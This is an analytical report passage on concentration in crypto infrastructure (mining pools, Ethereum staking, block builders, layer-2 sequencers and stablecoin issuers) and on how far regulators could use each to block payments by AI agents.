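A pool does not own its members' machines, and a miner can switch pools in minutes by changing a setting. On this view, a pool keeps its share only while its miners choose to stay, and they would leave over an order they disliked.

Miners can leave a pool that refuses some payments, but the refusals give them little reason to. Fees make up less than 1 per cent of what a block earns. They came to about $2,000 per block in early October, and a full block can hold more than 6,000 transactions, so leaving one out costs the whole pool about 30 cents, or less if another payment fills the space. Miners would also have to notice the omission. A miner who moves from AntPool to Poolin would probably still get templates from the same source. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain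 mining proxies* cites 0xB10C's data as evidence that many miners rarely or never leave Bitmain's templates.

In the best-known exodus, miners left the pool GHash.io for a different reason, because they feared that a pool with a majority of Bitcoin's computing power would destroy confidence in bitcoin and, with it, their own income. GHash.io, run by the exchange CEX.IO, passed 40 per cent in January 2014, and some miners left after a public outcry. It grew back and briefly exceeded 50 per cent in June. BitFury, a large mining company, withdrew some of its machines, and in July GHash.io promised to stay below 40 per cent. By 2015 it had only a few per cent, and it closed in 2016. The low price of bitcoin also contributed to the decline, because it led CEX.IO to suspend its own mining service in early 2015.

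Miners therefore respond to a visible threat to the whole network. AntPool and its suspected partners had a combined share of about 40 per cent in the first half of 2024, but it was split among pools with different names. GHash.io had roughly the same share when it first caused alarm. The share of AntPool and its suspected partners fell slowly to just over 30 per cent by April 2025.

After GHash.io, mining concentration fell until 2017, then rose again with other firms in the lead. This fits the first premise, but a regulator would have had to wait years for a new dominant pool.

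### China's ban and the rise of Foundry

When China banned mining in May 2021, a government rather than the miners broke up the concentration. Ju and colleagues argue that block production spread out again more slowly because only the largest and best-funded miners could easily afford to move their machines.

The country of the leading pool changed as well. Foundry, a US company, had mined its first blocks only at the end of 2020. In November 2021 it became the largest pool, at one point with more than 21 per cent of the computing power, as ForkLog's *Foundry mining pool leads hash rate* (2021) reported. By January 2023, within two years of the ban, it had 30 per cent, a larger share than any pool had held just before the ban.

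China's mining ban moved machines more than it moved pools. AntPool, F2Pool and ViaBTC, which all have Chinese founders, together mined 47 per cent of blocks in early October 2026. Some of the machines also stayed in China. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that the country still has 12.2 per cent of the world's mining power, behind the United States with 36.7 per cent and Russia with 17.2 per cent. The Chinese government has far more control over its territory than most governments, but it could not eliminate mining there in five years. It did push much of the business into the United States, where regulators can give orders to Foundry.

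### Protocols that let miners choose

Newer protocols let miners share income through a pool while choosing transactions themselves. With Stratum V2, a miner can build a block template, which the pool checks before paying for work on it. The pool DMND mined the first known block of this kind in late June 2026, for the company GoMining. Seven firms with about 75 per cent of computing power, including Foundry and AntPool, joined the protocol's working group in May, but only Braiins and DMND were using Stratum V2 in production by mid-2026, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Hashrate Distribution*. Miners in those two pools may still leave the choice of transactions to the pool, because the protocol also works with templates that the pool supplies.

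OCEAN has a similar system called DATUM. In July 2026 the pool began signalling support by default for a proposal to keep images and other non-financial data out of bitcoin transactions for a year. At least one member, Simple Mining, used DATUM to do the opposite, according to a news item on the site of the exchange LCX. OCEAN mined 2.9 per cent of blocks in early October, and not all of its members use DATUM. DMND was too small to appear in the figures. Miners who choose their own transactions within a pool therefore produce at most about 3 per cent of blocks. Even 3 per cent would be enough to get a payment through, after an average wait of about six hours, if the large pools merely left it out of their own blocks.

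### Who holds the staked ether

An Ethereum validator needs at least 32 ether and a computer that stays online, and withdrawing the coins can take days or weeks. Many holders pay someone else to stake for them. In liquid staking, a service such as Lido stakes the ether and gives the holder a receipt that can be sold or used as collateral. In custodial staking, an exchange such as Coinbase or Binance stakes its customers' ether, keeps the keys and passes on the rewards minus a fee. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that pooling in mining and delegation in staking both follow from the kind of resource these networks use to allocate influence. Liquid staking adds a network effect, because the most useful receipt is the one that most lenders accept and most traders hold.

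Lido's share of staked ether nevertheless fell. When Ethereum switched to staking in September 2022, the analytics firm Nansen put Lido at about 31 per cent, and Coinbase, Kraken and Binance together at about 30 per cent. Lido's share peaked at around 32 per cent in 2023 and was down to about 24 per cent by late 2025. Lido's token holders had voted overwhelmingly in 2022 against limiting its growth, so the fall was due to competition rather than self-restraint. Coinbase disclosed a share of 11.4 per cent in March 2025, and Binance had roughly 9 per cent late that year.

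Professional staking firms and newer liquid-staking services such as ether.fi took some of the difference. BitMine, a listed US company that buys ether as an investment, began large-scale staking in December 2025. Regulation also changed the shares. Kraken closed its staking service to US customers in 2023 as part of a settlement with the SEC and reopened it in much of the country two years later.

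### What a third, a half and two thirds allow

An Ethereum block becomes final once validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it. The other thresholds follow from this rule and from how validators choose between rival blocks.

| Share of stake | What its holders can do together | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| More than one third | Stop blocks from becoming final by not voting | They gradually lose their stake, and payments still enter blocks |
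| More than half | Reject every block that contains a given payment | They must keep it up, and everyone can see it |
| Two thirds | Make their own version of the ledger final | Other users can abandon that version and continue without them |

The penalty for not voting restores finality without anyone's intervention. If holders of 40 per cent of the stake stop voting, the remaining 60 per cent is less than the two thirds needed to make blocks final. The software then reduces the absent validators' coins at an accelerating rate. Once they have lost a quarter of their coins, their stake has fallen from 40 units to 30. The other validators' 60 units are then two thirds of the remaining 90, so blocks can become final again. Under the current rules this takes about two weeks.

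More than a third of the stake is also enough to make two contradictory versions of the ledger final. Each version needs votes from two thirds of the stake, so at least one third must have voted for both. Those double votes are signed, so they serve as evidence, and the protocol destroys part or all of the stake behind them.

A regulator needs the level of control shown in the second row of the table to keep an agent's payments off the chain permanently. Lido and Coinbase together had just under 40 per cent of the stake in March 2025. That was enough to stop finality, which would harm every user, but not enough to block the agent's payments permanently. Validators usually buy the contents of their blocks from specialist builders, so a validator's share of the stake does not show who chose the transactions.

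### Brands, operators, software and countries

Lido does not run validators itself. It distributes the ether staked through it among several dozen professional operators and many smaller ones, each with about 1 per cent of Ethereum's stake or less. Coinbase runs its own validators, which made it the largest single operator in March 2025, although more than twice as much ether was staked through Lido. Counting Lido as one party rather than many makes a large difference to any index of concentration. A 24 per cent share adds 576 points to the HHI if one party holds it, but only 16 if 36 operators divide it equally.

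For a regulator, counting operators is more useful than counting brands. An order to refuse a payment would have to reach each of Lido's operators, in whatever country it is based, whereas one order to Coinbase covers all of its validators. Lido has some influence, because its token holders choose the operators and could in principle drop any that disobeyed, but this would be slower and require a public vote. Operators are hard to count exactly because firms such as Figment and Kiln run validators for several brands at once.

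Software is often more concentrated than ownership. In early 2024 about 84 per cent of Ethereum validators used one program, Geth, to execute transactions. A serious bug in a program used by validators with more than two thirds of the stake could make an invalid ledger final. Geth's share has since fallen, but in December 2025 a fault in Prysm, which about a fifth of validators used for voting, cut participation to about 75 per cent of the stake, not far above the two thirds needed for finality.

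This kind of concentration gives a regulator less power than the percentages suggest, because developers cannot force anyone to install an update. Most large Bitcoin pools use versions of one program, Bitcoin Core. Its developers released version 28 in October 2024, but Foundry, F2Pool and AntPool did not adopt it until May or June 2025, and some pools delay on purpose, according to *Bitcoin Core versions run by mining pools* (2025). A change meant to block payments would presumably spread even more slowly.

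Bitcoin mining looks about as concentrated by country as by pool. The top three countries have about 66 per cent of the computing power, by Philpot's estimate, and the top three pools mined 64 per cent of blocks. But a miner's machines and its pool can be under different governments. A miner in Texas may use a Chinese company's block template, and a miner in Paraguay may use Foundry's. The four US-based pools in the October figures (Foundry, MARA, Luxor and OCEAN) mined about 37 per cent of blocks, so a US order to all four would cover well under half of blocks. In staking, the location of the machine matters even less. Coinbase has spread its validators over data centres in several countries, but they all depend on a company that US regulators supervise.

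### Solana compared

Stake on Solana, another large staking network, started out more dispersed but has been growing more concentrated. Coin holders can assign their stake directly to a validator without handing over the coins, so they don't need a service like Lido to take part, although liquid staking is also available. Solana's largest validators each have only a few per cent of the stake.

The number of Solana validators fell from about 2,500 in early 2023 to about 800 in January 2026. Over the same period, the smallest number that together held a third of the stake, enough to halt the network, fell from 31 to about 20. Cost is a likely reason. A Solana validator needs a powerful server and pays up to about one SOL a day in voting fees, however little stake it has, so small validators lose money unless someone subsidises them. This is the economy of scale that the BIS economists described,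 and it is much stronger on Solana than on Ethereum.

Solana is also a test of Ju and colleagues' theory that staking networks stay dispersed because coins are easy to move. Ju and colleagues acknowledge a possible opposite effect, since well-funded operators can also expand faster when the resource is easy to acquire. Solana's quick recovery from the Hetzner shutdown fits the theory. Small validators have slowly dropped out since then because of running costs, and the ease of moving coins did not prevent this. Even so, about 20 validators control a third of Solana's stake, which makes it far more dispersed than Bitcoin, where Foundry and AntPool alone mined nearly half of the blocks in early October.

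## Who chooses the transactions: block building

In December 2025, specialist builders competed in auctions to supply the contents of more than 92.5 per cent of Ethereum's blocks (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*). Three builders now win nearly all of these auctions.

### The profit in ordering transactions

The auction exists because transaction order is worth money. Many DeFi exchanges hold reserves of two tokens and set the price by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. Suppose an exchange holds 100 ETH and 100,000 units of another token, and ignore fees. A user who pays in 10 ETH should receive 9,091 units of that token, because 110 × 90,909 is about 100 × 100,000.

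A trader who sees this purchase waiting in the public pool of pending transactions can first buy 9,091 tokens, also for 10 ETH. This raises the price, so the user receives only 7,576 tokens. The trader then sells the 9,091 tokens for 11.80 ETH, making a profit of 1.80 ETH at the user's expense. This is called a sandwich attack, and users can limit the damage by setting a minimum amount they will accept. Duschang's *Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum* traces a real sandwich attack in which the victim's transaction had waited in the public pool for ten seconds.

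Such profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV), which covers any money available from adding, leaving out or reordering transactions in a block. Much of it is less predatory than a sandwich attack. Some traders, for example, buy on one exchange and sell on another until the prices match. This helps other users, and these traders will also pay to have their transactions go first.

### An auction every 12 seconds

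Separating the job of proposing a block from the job of building it, known as proposer-builder separation, works as follows:

1. A user signs a transaction and sends it to the public pool or, to avoid a sandwich, privately to one or more builders.
2. Searchers, who are traders running automated programs, look for profitable orderings. They put the transactions they need into a bundle with a fixed order and offer builders a payment for including it.
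3. Each builder combines bundles and other transactions into a full block and bids part of its value. Builders keep revising their bids as new transactions arrive.
4. A relay receives the blocks, checks that they are valid and shows the proposer only the header, or summary, of the one with the highest bid.
5. The proposer signs that header. The relay then releases the full block to the network, and the builder keeps whatever the block earned above the bid.

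The relay exists because the proposer and the builder can't trust each other. A proposer who saw the contents early could copy the profitable trades and pay nothing, and a builder who got the proposer's signature early could fail to deliver the block. A relay can also decline to pass a block on, and some filter out blocks with payments involving sanctioned addresses. Ultrasound, which *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race* describes as the relay with the largest share, does not filter them.

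Speed matters a lot in this auction. Some relays skip the validity check for builders who post a deposit, and they send live updates on the leading bid. The top builders have moved their machines closer to the relays to respond faster.

### Protecting small validators

The auction lets someone running one validator at home sell a block to the same bidders that Coinbase sells to. Without it, the validators with the best trading software would earn the most from ordering transactions. Small validators would fall behind or hand their coins to a large staking firm, and staking would become more concentrated. Flashbots, a research and development firm, released the auction software, MEV-Boost, when Ethereum switched to staking.

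The design has mostly worked for validators. Rosenmayr and Samadi (2026) calculate in *The State of Ethereum Block Building since 2024, Part II* that validators received $1.36 billion from block contents between the start of 2024 and mid-2026. Builders kept $404 million, part of which they later refunded to the traders and apps that sent them transactions. Validators therefore got at least 77 per cent of the total. But large builders now have the advantages of skill and scale that the auction took away from large validators.

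### Current shares

In late 2022 no builder had more than 20 per cent of the market. By September 2024, Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7 per cent. A mid-2026 snapshot from Rated's *PBS Landscape*, which covers about 7,050 blocks or roughly one day, gives these shares:

| Builder | Share of blocks | Contribution to HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Titan | 50.6% | 2,557 |
| BuilderNet | 29.9% | 894 |
| Quasar | 15.5% | 240 |
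| 13 others | 4.0% | 3 |

The HHI is about 3,700, twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market and far above the higher estimate for Bitcoin mining, 2,150. The HHI is based on only one day of data, but Duschang's figures for 2026 are similar, with Titan at 47.6 per cent and BuilderNet at 26.0 per cent.

BuilderNet is hard to count because it is a shared system, not a firm. Flashbots, Beaverbuild and the Ethereum software company Nethermind launched it to break up what Blockworks' *Flashbots' BuilderNet to address Ethereum block builder centralization* calls a duopoly of Beaverbuild and Titan. Each operator runs its own copy and submits its own bids, but all share the transactions they receive. The software runs in secure hardware designed to stop even the operator from reading pending transactions or changing how the program treats them.

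If BuilderNet counts as three equal operators, the HHI falls to about 3,100. Rosenmayr and Samadi report that Beaverbuild seems to have stopped running its copy of the software, which would leave two equal operators and an HHI of about 3,250. The market is highly concentrated on either count. The number of operators also matters in practice to a regulator. An operator told to refuse certain payments could switch its copy off, but if the hardware works as designed, it could not add a filter without losing access to the shared transactions. An order to whoever maintains the common software might be more effective. Titan would be simpler to regulate because it belongs to one company, Gattaca.

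Titan's share of blocks also understates its position, since it takes 80 to 85 per cent of the money that builders keep. For every dollar it pays validators, it keeps more than 80 cents before refunds, up from about 30 cents in mid-2025, while most other builders keep around 20 cents. A builder can keep that much only if its blocks are worth far more than the next-best bid, which requires transactions that its rivals don't have.

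### Exclusive order flow

Exclusive order flow is a stream of transactions that goes to only one builder, or very few. Zhang and colleagues made the most complete attempt to measure it, collecting all 889 million Ethereum transactions from September 2023 to August 2025. Trades were 17 per cent of the transactions but brought in 79 per cent of builders' revenue. Grouping the trades by the contract each one called gave 164,249 order flows.

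A flow isn't exclusive just because most of it ends up in Titan's blocks, since Titan builds most blocks anyway. The researchers therefore compared each flow with the market. If pᵢ is the fraction of a flow's payments that went to builder i in a given week, and sᵢ is that builder's share of blocks, the difference is:

D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ ÷ sᵢ)

D is zero if the flow matches market shares exactly. With natural logarithms, a flow that goes entirely to a builder with half the market has a D of 0.69, and one that goes entirely to a builder with 1 per cent has a D of 4.6. The researchers multiplied each week's D by the square root of the flow's payments and added up the weekly results. They used this weighting so that small flows would not look exclusive by chance.

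They found 75 exclusive flows, 68 of them previously unreported, which paid builders about 280,600 ETH. That was 71 per cent of trading-related revenue and about 56 per cent of all builder revenue.

The cut-off is imprecise. Zhang and colleagues set it using 175 contracts whose status they already knew, and it reached 0.78 on a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. Because size counts towards the score, a very large flow can pass even if it favours one builder only slightly. The main gateway to Uniswap, which anyone can use, scored just above the cut-off, and the researchers removed it by hand. Some of the 71 per cent therefore probably went to several builders. However, Rosenmayr and Samadi cite earlier research that used a relay's private records of losing bids and found that exclusive transactions supplied 85 per cent of the value in winning blocks. The two studies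 measure different things, but both attribute most of the value to transactions that rival builders lacked.

A growing part of this revenue comes from traders who buy on-chain and sell on an ordinary crypto exchange, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise such trades, which look like plain purchases on the ledger because the other half happens elsewhere. They found 322 such flows, which brought in 23 per cent of trading-related revenue. Two of them accounted for 56 per cent of that amount. This trading needs capital on both exchanges and exposes the trader to price changes between the two trades, so few firms can do it well, and a builder gains a lot by signing up one of them.

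### Four eras

Zhang and colleagues divide the market's history by its HHI and by what gave the leading builders their advantage.

| Era | Dates | Main advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis | September 2022 to January 2023 | Links to validators and fast network connections |
| Algorithm Wars | January to October 2023 | Better software for finding profitable orderings |
| EOF Moats | October 2023 to October 2024 | Exclusive order flow |
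| Oligopoly | October 2024 to August 2025 | An established position, with three builders at about 90 per cent |

Good software gave no builder a lasting lead, because finished blocks are public and rivals can work out how a builder made them. Private deals with searchers are much harder to copy. They also reinforce themselves, because searchers prefer the builder most likely to win the next auction, and their bundles make that builder more likely to win.

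In the third era, Titan's and Beaverbuild's market shares closely tracked the revenue from their exclusive flows. This relationship broke down in the fourth era. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the leaders no longer needed steady exclusive flow to keep their lead, because their size attracted searchers anyway and they could afford to pay more for some blocks than the blocks earned. Small builders that won exclusive flows in this period did not grow.

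This reading rests on correlations, which would also weaken if a leader's deals and market share both stayed high and steady. Later events make it less convincing. In mid-2025 Beaverbuild, then level with Titan at about 40 per cent, announced that it would close its own builder and move its order flow to BuilderNet, but much of the flow did not follow. Maestro, a popular trading bot on the messaging app Telegram, moved to BuilderNet at first but has preferred Titan since about February 2026. The largest sandwich trader, known as jaredfromsubway, had used Beaverbuild exclusively and now sends its bundles to every large builder. Titan appears to have exclusive deals with 12 of the 50 largest payers of priority fees, and BuilderNet with one. Beaverbuild's established position evidently did not protect its business once it offered these customers a service they liked less.

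### Does the design cause the oligopoly?

Zhang and colleagues go further and call concentration inevitable under proposer-builder separation. They argue that the design lacks three conditions for a competitive market because costs per block fall as a builder grows, large builders know more than their rivals, and newcomers cannot attract searchers without already winning blocks. The auction makes this worse because a bid 0.001 ETH below the winner's earns nothing.

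The mechanism is plausible, but the data don't show that it is inevitable. The same auction was running in 2023, when several builders were still competing on software, so its design can't fully explain the rise in concentration that followed. The data also can't be compared with an Ethereum without proposer-builder separation, where validators might have made the same exclusive deals themselves and concentration might have appeared in staking.

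New builders can also enter the market. Quasar has built most of its 15.5 per cent share since mid-2025, first by paying more for blocks than they were worth and then by winning blocks at no profit. Its entry was expensive, but it shows that "insurmountable", Zhang and colleagues' description of the barrier to newcomers, is too strong. Rosenmayr and Samadi argue that deals are renegotiated all the time and that Titan must keep earning its customers. Their firm, Greenfield, has invested in Titan's parent company, so they have an interest in this view, but the migration away from Beaverbuild supports it.

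They also offer a narrower explanation. Traders want privacy, refunds, faster confirmation and orders that execute only under certain conditions. The auction provides none of these, so traders arrange them with individual builders. If this explanation is right, an auction with more features could reduce concentration while keeping proposing and building separate. Some developers are working on relays that would add a losing builder's exclusive transactions to the winning block.

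The first premise depends less on whether Titan can lose its lead than on whether the market would disperse if it did. So far, the fall of a leading builder has not dispersed the market. Beaverbuild's share under its own name fell from about 40 per cent to under 1 per cent, and Titan took most of Beaverbuild's best customers. Block building is therefore much better evidence of re-centralisation than mining or staking. It started with no dominant firm, became a near-duopoly within two years and stayed concentrated after one of the two leaders left.

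### What a builder can refuse

Like validators, builders that exclude a public-pool payment from their blocks only delay it. If they build a fraction p of blocks and everyone else includes the payment, the average extra wait is p ÷ (1 − p) blocks. That is about one block (12 seconds) for Titan alone, and about 24 blocks (just under five minutes) for Titan, BuilderNet and Quasar together. The wait would be much longer only if the small builders and the validators who still build their own blocks also refused the payment.

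Developers have planned two changes to this system. One of them, EIP-7732 (EIP stands for Ethereum Improvement Proposal), would move the auction's final exchange into Ethereum's own rules. The builder would commit to a block and a payment, the proposer would accept, and a committee of validators would then vote on whether the builder released the contents on time. The proposer would be paid even if the builder failed to deliver. Chowdhary (2026), in *Glamsterdam Enshrines Proposer-Builder Separation*, says this strengthens resistance to censorship because the network no longer depends on outside go-betweens. That is true of relays, which would no longer be necessary, but the change would not weaken builders. The highest bidder would still choose the transactions, and exclusive flow would still determine who can bid highest.

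EIP-7732 is the main part of Glamsterdam, Ethereum's next upgrade. It went live on one test network in October 2026, and developers postponed the next test from 26 October to 15 December. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026) reports that a review of the upgrade's effects on existing smart contracts found 200 issues, 24 of which require owners to upgrade or move their contracts. The tentative date for the main network is 26 January 2027.

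Fork-choice enforced inclusion lists (FOCIL, or EIP-7805) would reduce builders' power to exclude transactions. For every block, a random committee of validators, set at 16 in the draft, would publish lists of transactions they had seen waiting in the public pool. A builder would have to include these if they were valid and there was room, and other validators would vote against a block that left them out. Only one member would need to list a payment. If 80 per cent of validators declined to list it, all 16 members would decline only about 3 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁶), so the next block would have to include the payment about 97 per cent of the time.

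On 3 December 2026, however, Ethereum's developers agreed to drop FOCIL from Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that FOCIL's own champions led the withdrawal and that all six teams who write the software for executing transactions supported it. They thought the proposal was too complex and not ready, and they wanted to concentrate on new kinds of signature that quantum computers could not break. Developers still have to ratify the decision on a call the following week. Hegotá is planned for between March and July 2027, so builders will keep their discretion at least until a later upgrade.

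### Layer-2 networks and their single sequencers

Most large layer-2 networks use a single operator, the sequencer, rather than an auction between competing builders. The sequencer receives transactions directly from users, orders them and later posts a compressed record to the main chain. Coinbase runs the sequencer for Base, where many AI agents make their payments.

Coinbase can, on its own, refuse any transaction sent to Base's sequencer because of the sender, the recipient or the contract involved, and no rival can include it instead. But it cannot forge a payment from a wallet whose keys it does not hold. Linea, another layer-2 network, used this kind of power in June 2024. After thieves took about $6.8 million from Velocore, an exchange on the network, Linea's team stopped its sequencer for about an hour and blocked the thieves' addresses. A single sequencer can also fail by accident,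 as Base's did for 33 minutes in August 2025, which stops ordinary payments for everyone.

Base's users can get around the sequencer by sending their transactions to a Base contract on the Ethereum main chain. Under rules that Base took from Optimism, the network whose software it started from, every Base block refers to an Ethereum block and must import all the transactions waiting in it. Coinbase therefore can't leave out individual transactions. It could only stop importing altogether, and after about half an hour its blocks could no longer carry ordinary transactions. If it posted nothing valid for 12 hours, other computers on the network would work out the next blocks from the main chain without it.

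This route protects savings much better than small payments. A forced transaction uses very roughly 100,000 units of gas, which costs about 31 cents at early December 2026 prices (2 gwei per unit and $1,550 per ether). That is nearly as much as the average payment through Coinbase's agent protocol. The sender also needs ether on the main chain and software that can call the contract, and may have to wait hours for a payment that normally takes a second or two. An agent that buys data a few cents at a time could not work this way, but it could still move its balance off Base if it can sign without Coinbase's help.

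The route's security also depends on contracts that Base can upgrade. Since April 2025 a council with outside members has had to approve such upgrades, so Coinbase cannot close the route on its own.

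## Stablecoin issuers and the power to freeze

A stablecoin issuer can stop a payment altogether, whereas block producers and builders can usually only delay it, because someone else will include it. If Circle has blocked Bob's address in the USDC contract, his USDC payment to Alice fails no matter who builds the block, because every node runs the same contract and gets the same result.

### From bank deposit to token and back

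The issuer of a reserve-backed stablecoin creates tokens when a customer sends it money by bank transfer. Suppose a business with an account at Circle sends it $1 million. Circle adds the money to its reserve, which consists mainly of short-term US government debt, overnight loans secured on such debt, and bank deposits. It then creates (mints) 1 million USDC at the customer's blockchain address. To redeem the tokens, the customer sends them back to Circle, which destroys (burns) them and wires $1 million from the reserve.

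Few holders deal directly with an issuer. Tether, which issues USDT, redeems only for customers whose identity it has verified, and only $100,000 or more at a time. Everyone else buys and sells on the secondary market, mostly through exchanges. Direct customers keep the price there close to a dollar. If USDC falls to 99 cents, one of them can buy a million tokens for $990,000, redeem them for $1 million and keep the difference. This buying pushes the price back up.

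No dollars move between minting and redemption. When Bob pays Alice 50 USDC, the contract subtracts 50 from his balance and adds 50 to hers. Circle doesn't have to approve the payment. It can see both addresses on the public ledger, but it generally doesn't know who owns them unless the owner is a direct customer.

### How a freeze works

To freeze an address, the issuer sends a transaction to its own contract, which adds the address to a blacklist. The contract checks this list before every transfer and rejects prohibited ones. Because the check is part of the token, no exchange, wallet or application can skip it. Daodu (2026) notes in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that a freeze covers only the issuer's own token, so the owner of a frozen address can still spend any ether it holds.

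The two main stablecoins, USDC and USDT, handle freezes differently. The USDC contract rejects transfers to and from a listed address. On Ethereum, a listed address can still receive USDT but cannot send it. Tether can also destroy the frozen tokens and issue new ones to somebody else, such as the victim of a theft. Each blockchain has its own copy of the token contract, so an issuer has to repeat the freeze on every chain where the target holds tokens.

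Anyone can see a freeze on the public ledger. On 9 November 2026 Tether blocked five addresses holding 24.35 million USDT, and all five entries appeared in the same Ethereum block, according to EconoTimes' *Tether Blocks Five Ethereum Addresses Holding 24.35 Million USDT* (2026). The ledger doesn't record the reason for a freeze or who asked for it.

A freeze applies to an address, not to a person or a program. It doesn't recover tokens that have already left the address, and the owner can create another address for free. It therefore works best against a large balance that the issuer finds before the owner moves it.

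### Market shares since 2022

*Stablecoins as the Monetary Substrate for AI Agents* (Airre and Lijour) puts the total value of stablecoins at $305.8 billion and USDT's share at about 60 per cent, or roughly $183 billion. Circle had about $75 billion of USDC in circulation at the end of 2025. The next largest issuers were Sky, formerly MakerDAO, with roughly $10 billion in its two tokens, DAI and USDS, and Ethena, with about $6 billion. PayPal's token and USD1, from a company linked to President Trump's family, each totalled between $3 billion and $4 billion.

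The shares have moved a lot since 2022. These are approximate year-end figures:

| Year | All stablecoins | USDT | USDC | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $138 billion | 48% | 32% | 3,500 |
| 2023 | $130 billion | 70% | 19% | 5,300 |
| 2025 | $307 billion | 61% | 24% | 4,300 |

Two events in early 2023 explain most of the jump in concentration. In February, New York's financial regulator ordered Paxos, which it supervised directly, to stop minting BUSD. This Binance-branded token was the third-largest stablecoin, with about 12 per cent of the market. In March, Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of Circle's reserve for USDC. USDC fell to about 88 cents before the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits, and many holders did not come back. Much of the business went to Tether, which is based outside the United States, so the New York regulator's order helped an issuer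 it did not supervise.

The stablecoin market has always been concentrated, so it never really re-centralised, and the same is true of the exchanges that hold customers' coins. By the end of 2025 it was more concentrated than block building, as measured by HHI. Orders to Tether and Circle alone would cover about 85 per cent of all stablecoins.

### DAI and its reserves

DAI was designed to work without an issuer of this kind. A user locks up crypto worth more than the DAI they want, and a smart contract mints the tokens as a loan. If the collateral loses too much value, the system sells it. The first version, launched in 2017, accepted only ether as collateral.

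That changed in March 2020, when the price of ether crashed. Borrowers rushed to buy DAI to repay their loans, and its price rose well above a dollar. MakerDAO's token holders voted to accept USDC as collateral to increase the supply. Later that year they added a facility that swaps USDC for DAI one for one, which held the price steady but added large amounts of Circle's USDC to the reserves. By August 2022 USDC accounted for more than half of DAI's backing, and when USDC fell below a dollar in March 2023, DAI did too.

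Sky has since moved part of the reserves into other assets, including funds that hold US government debt. Circle cannot freeze these assets, but they depend on custodians and fund managers who must obey courts. DAI's successor, USDS, launched in 2024 without a freeze function. Sky's token holders can add one by voting to upgrade the contract.

This is a clear case of re-centralisation, caused by the demand for a steady price, but its value to a regulator is limited. The DAI contract has no blacklist, so nobody can freeze one holder's DAI. Circle could freeze the USDC in Sky's swap facility to reach one user, but that would damage the backing of every DAI and USDS. The ability to seize reserves gives a government power over Sky, which might then change its rules, but it doesn't let the government stop a particular payment.

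Stablecoins that avoid such reserves are tiny. LUSD, which is backed only by ether and runs on a contract that nobody can change, had a supply of tens of millions of dollars in late 2025, compared with about $300 billion for all stablecoins. Anyone creating $100 of LUSD has to lock up at least $110 of ether, which limits how many people want to do it.

### The Binance theft

The largest test of freezing so far came on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.4 billion from the exchange Binance. Chowdhary (2026), in *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour*, reconstructs the response, and the analytics firm TRM Labs likewise put the first hour's freezes at about $2.4 billion, as EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) reported. Daodu gives the amounts that each party announced:

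| Who froze | What they froze |
|---|---|
| Tether | $1.57 billion in USDT |
| Circle | More than $800 million in USDC |
| Ripple | About $40 million in its stablecoin, RLUSD |
| World Liberty Financial | $27 million in USD1, and 48 million of its own WLFI tokens |
| Arbitrum's Security Council | 8,425 ETH (about $19 million) and 74.6 million Arbitrum tokens |

The analytics firm Elliptic later estimated that about 44 per cent of the $6.43 billion taken had been frozen, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). That is around $2.8 billion, which left about $3.6 billion unfrozen a week after the theft.

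The ether is the surprising item in the table because ether has no issuer. Arbitrum is a layer-2 network whose Security Council can make emergency changes to the network's software. The council used this power to move the thieves' ether without their private key. How hard it is to freeze ether on a layer-2 network therefore depends on the network's rules for upgrading its software. Ethereum's main chain has no comparable council.

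A freeze is also only a first step towards taking the money permanently. *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department has asked a court for permanent ownership of more than $1.1 billion in USDC linked to the theft. Forfeiture matters less for controlling an agent, because the agent can't spend a frozen balance, whoever ends up owning it.

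In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reports that within days they had converted some of it to bitcoin and other assets and spread it over thousands of addresses. Two months later Bybit's chief executive said that less than 4 per cent was frozen. Issuers may also have become faster between the two thefts, but the main reason a larger share was frozen in the Binance case is probably that those thieves took billions in tokens that had an issuer.

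### How often issuers freeze, and for whom

Freezes have become routine. B2Broker's *Tether Freezes $150 Million in USDT* reports that Tether blacklisted 312 addresses in 2021 and 563 in total between November 2017 and early 2022. The compliance firm AMLBot counted 7,268 addresses with about $3.3 billion from 2023 to 2025, or around 2,400 addresses a year. The earlier count seems to cover only Ethereum, so the true growth is smaller than these figures suggest. By April 2026 Tether's own total was more than $4.4 billion, according to Value The Markets' *Tether Takes Action Against Illicit Activities by Freezing $344 Million in USDT*. The Binance freeze alone increased that total by more than a third.

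Circle freezes far less than Tether. AMLBot counted 372 addresses and $109 million frozen by Circle from 2023 to 2025. That is about a thirtieth of Tether's total by value, although Circle had roughly a third as many tokens in circulation. Some of the difference reflects who uses each token, but the two companies also follow different policies.

Circle's published policy is to block an address when a law, a court or a competent authority requires it, or when the address threatens the security of the USDC network. Tether also acts on informal requests from police and on its own judgement. It says it works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries, and that $2.1 billion of the $4.4 billion it has frozen came from cases with US authorities. A Hong Kong guide for businesses, *Whitepaper (Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk)* (2026), lists the usual triggers across issuers: official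 requests, sanctions matches, money flows that look like fraud or laundering, and precautions during technical migrations or major incidents.

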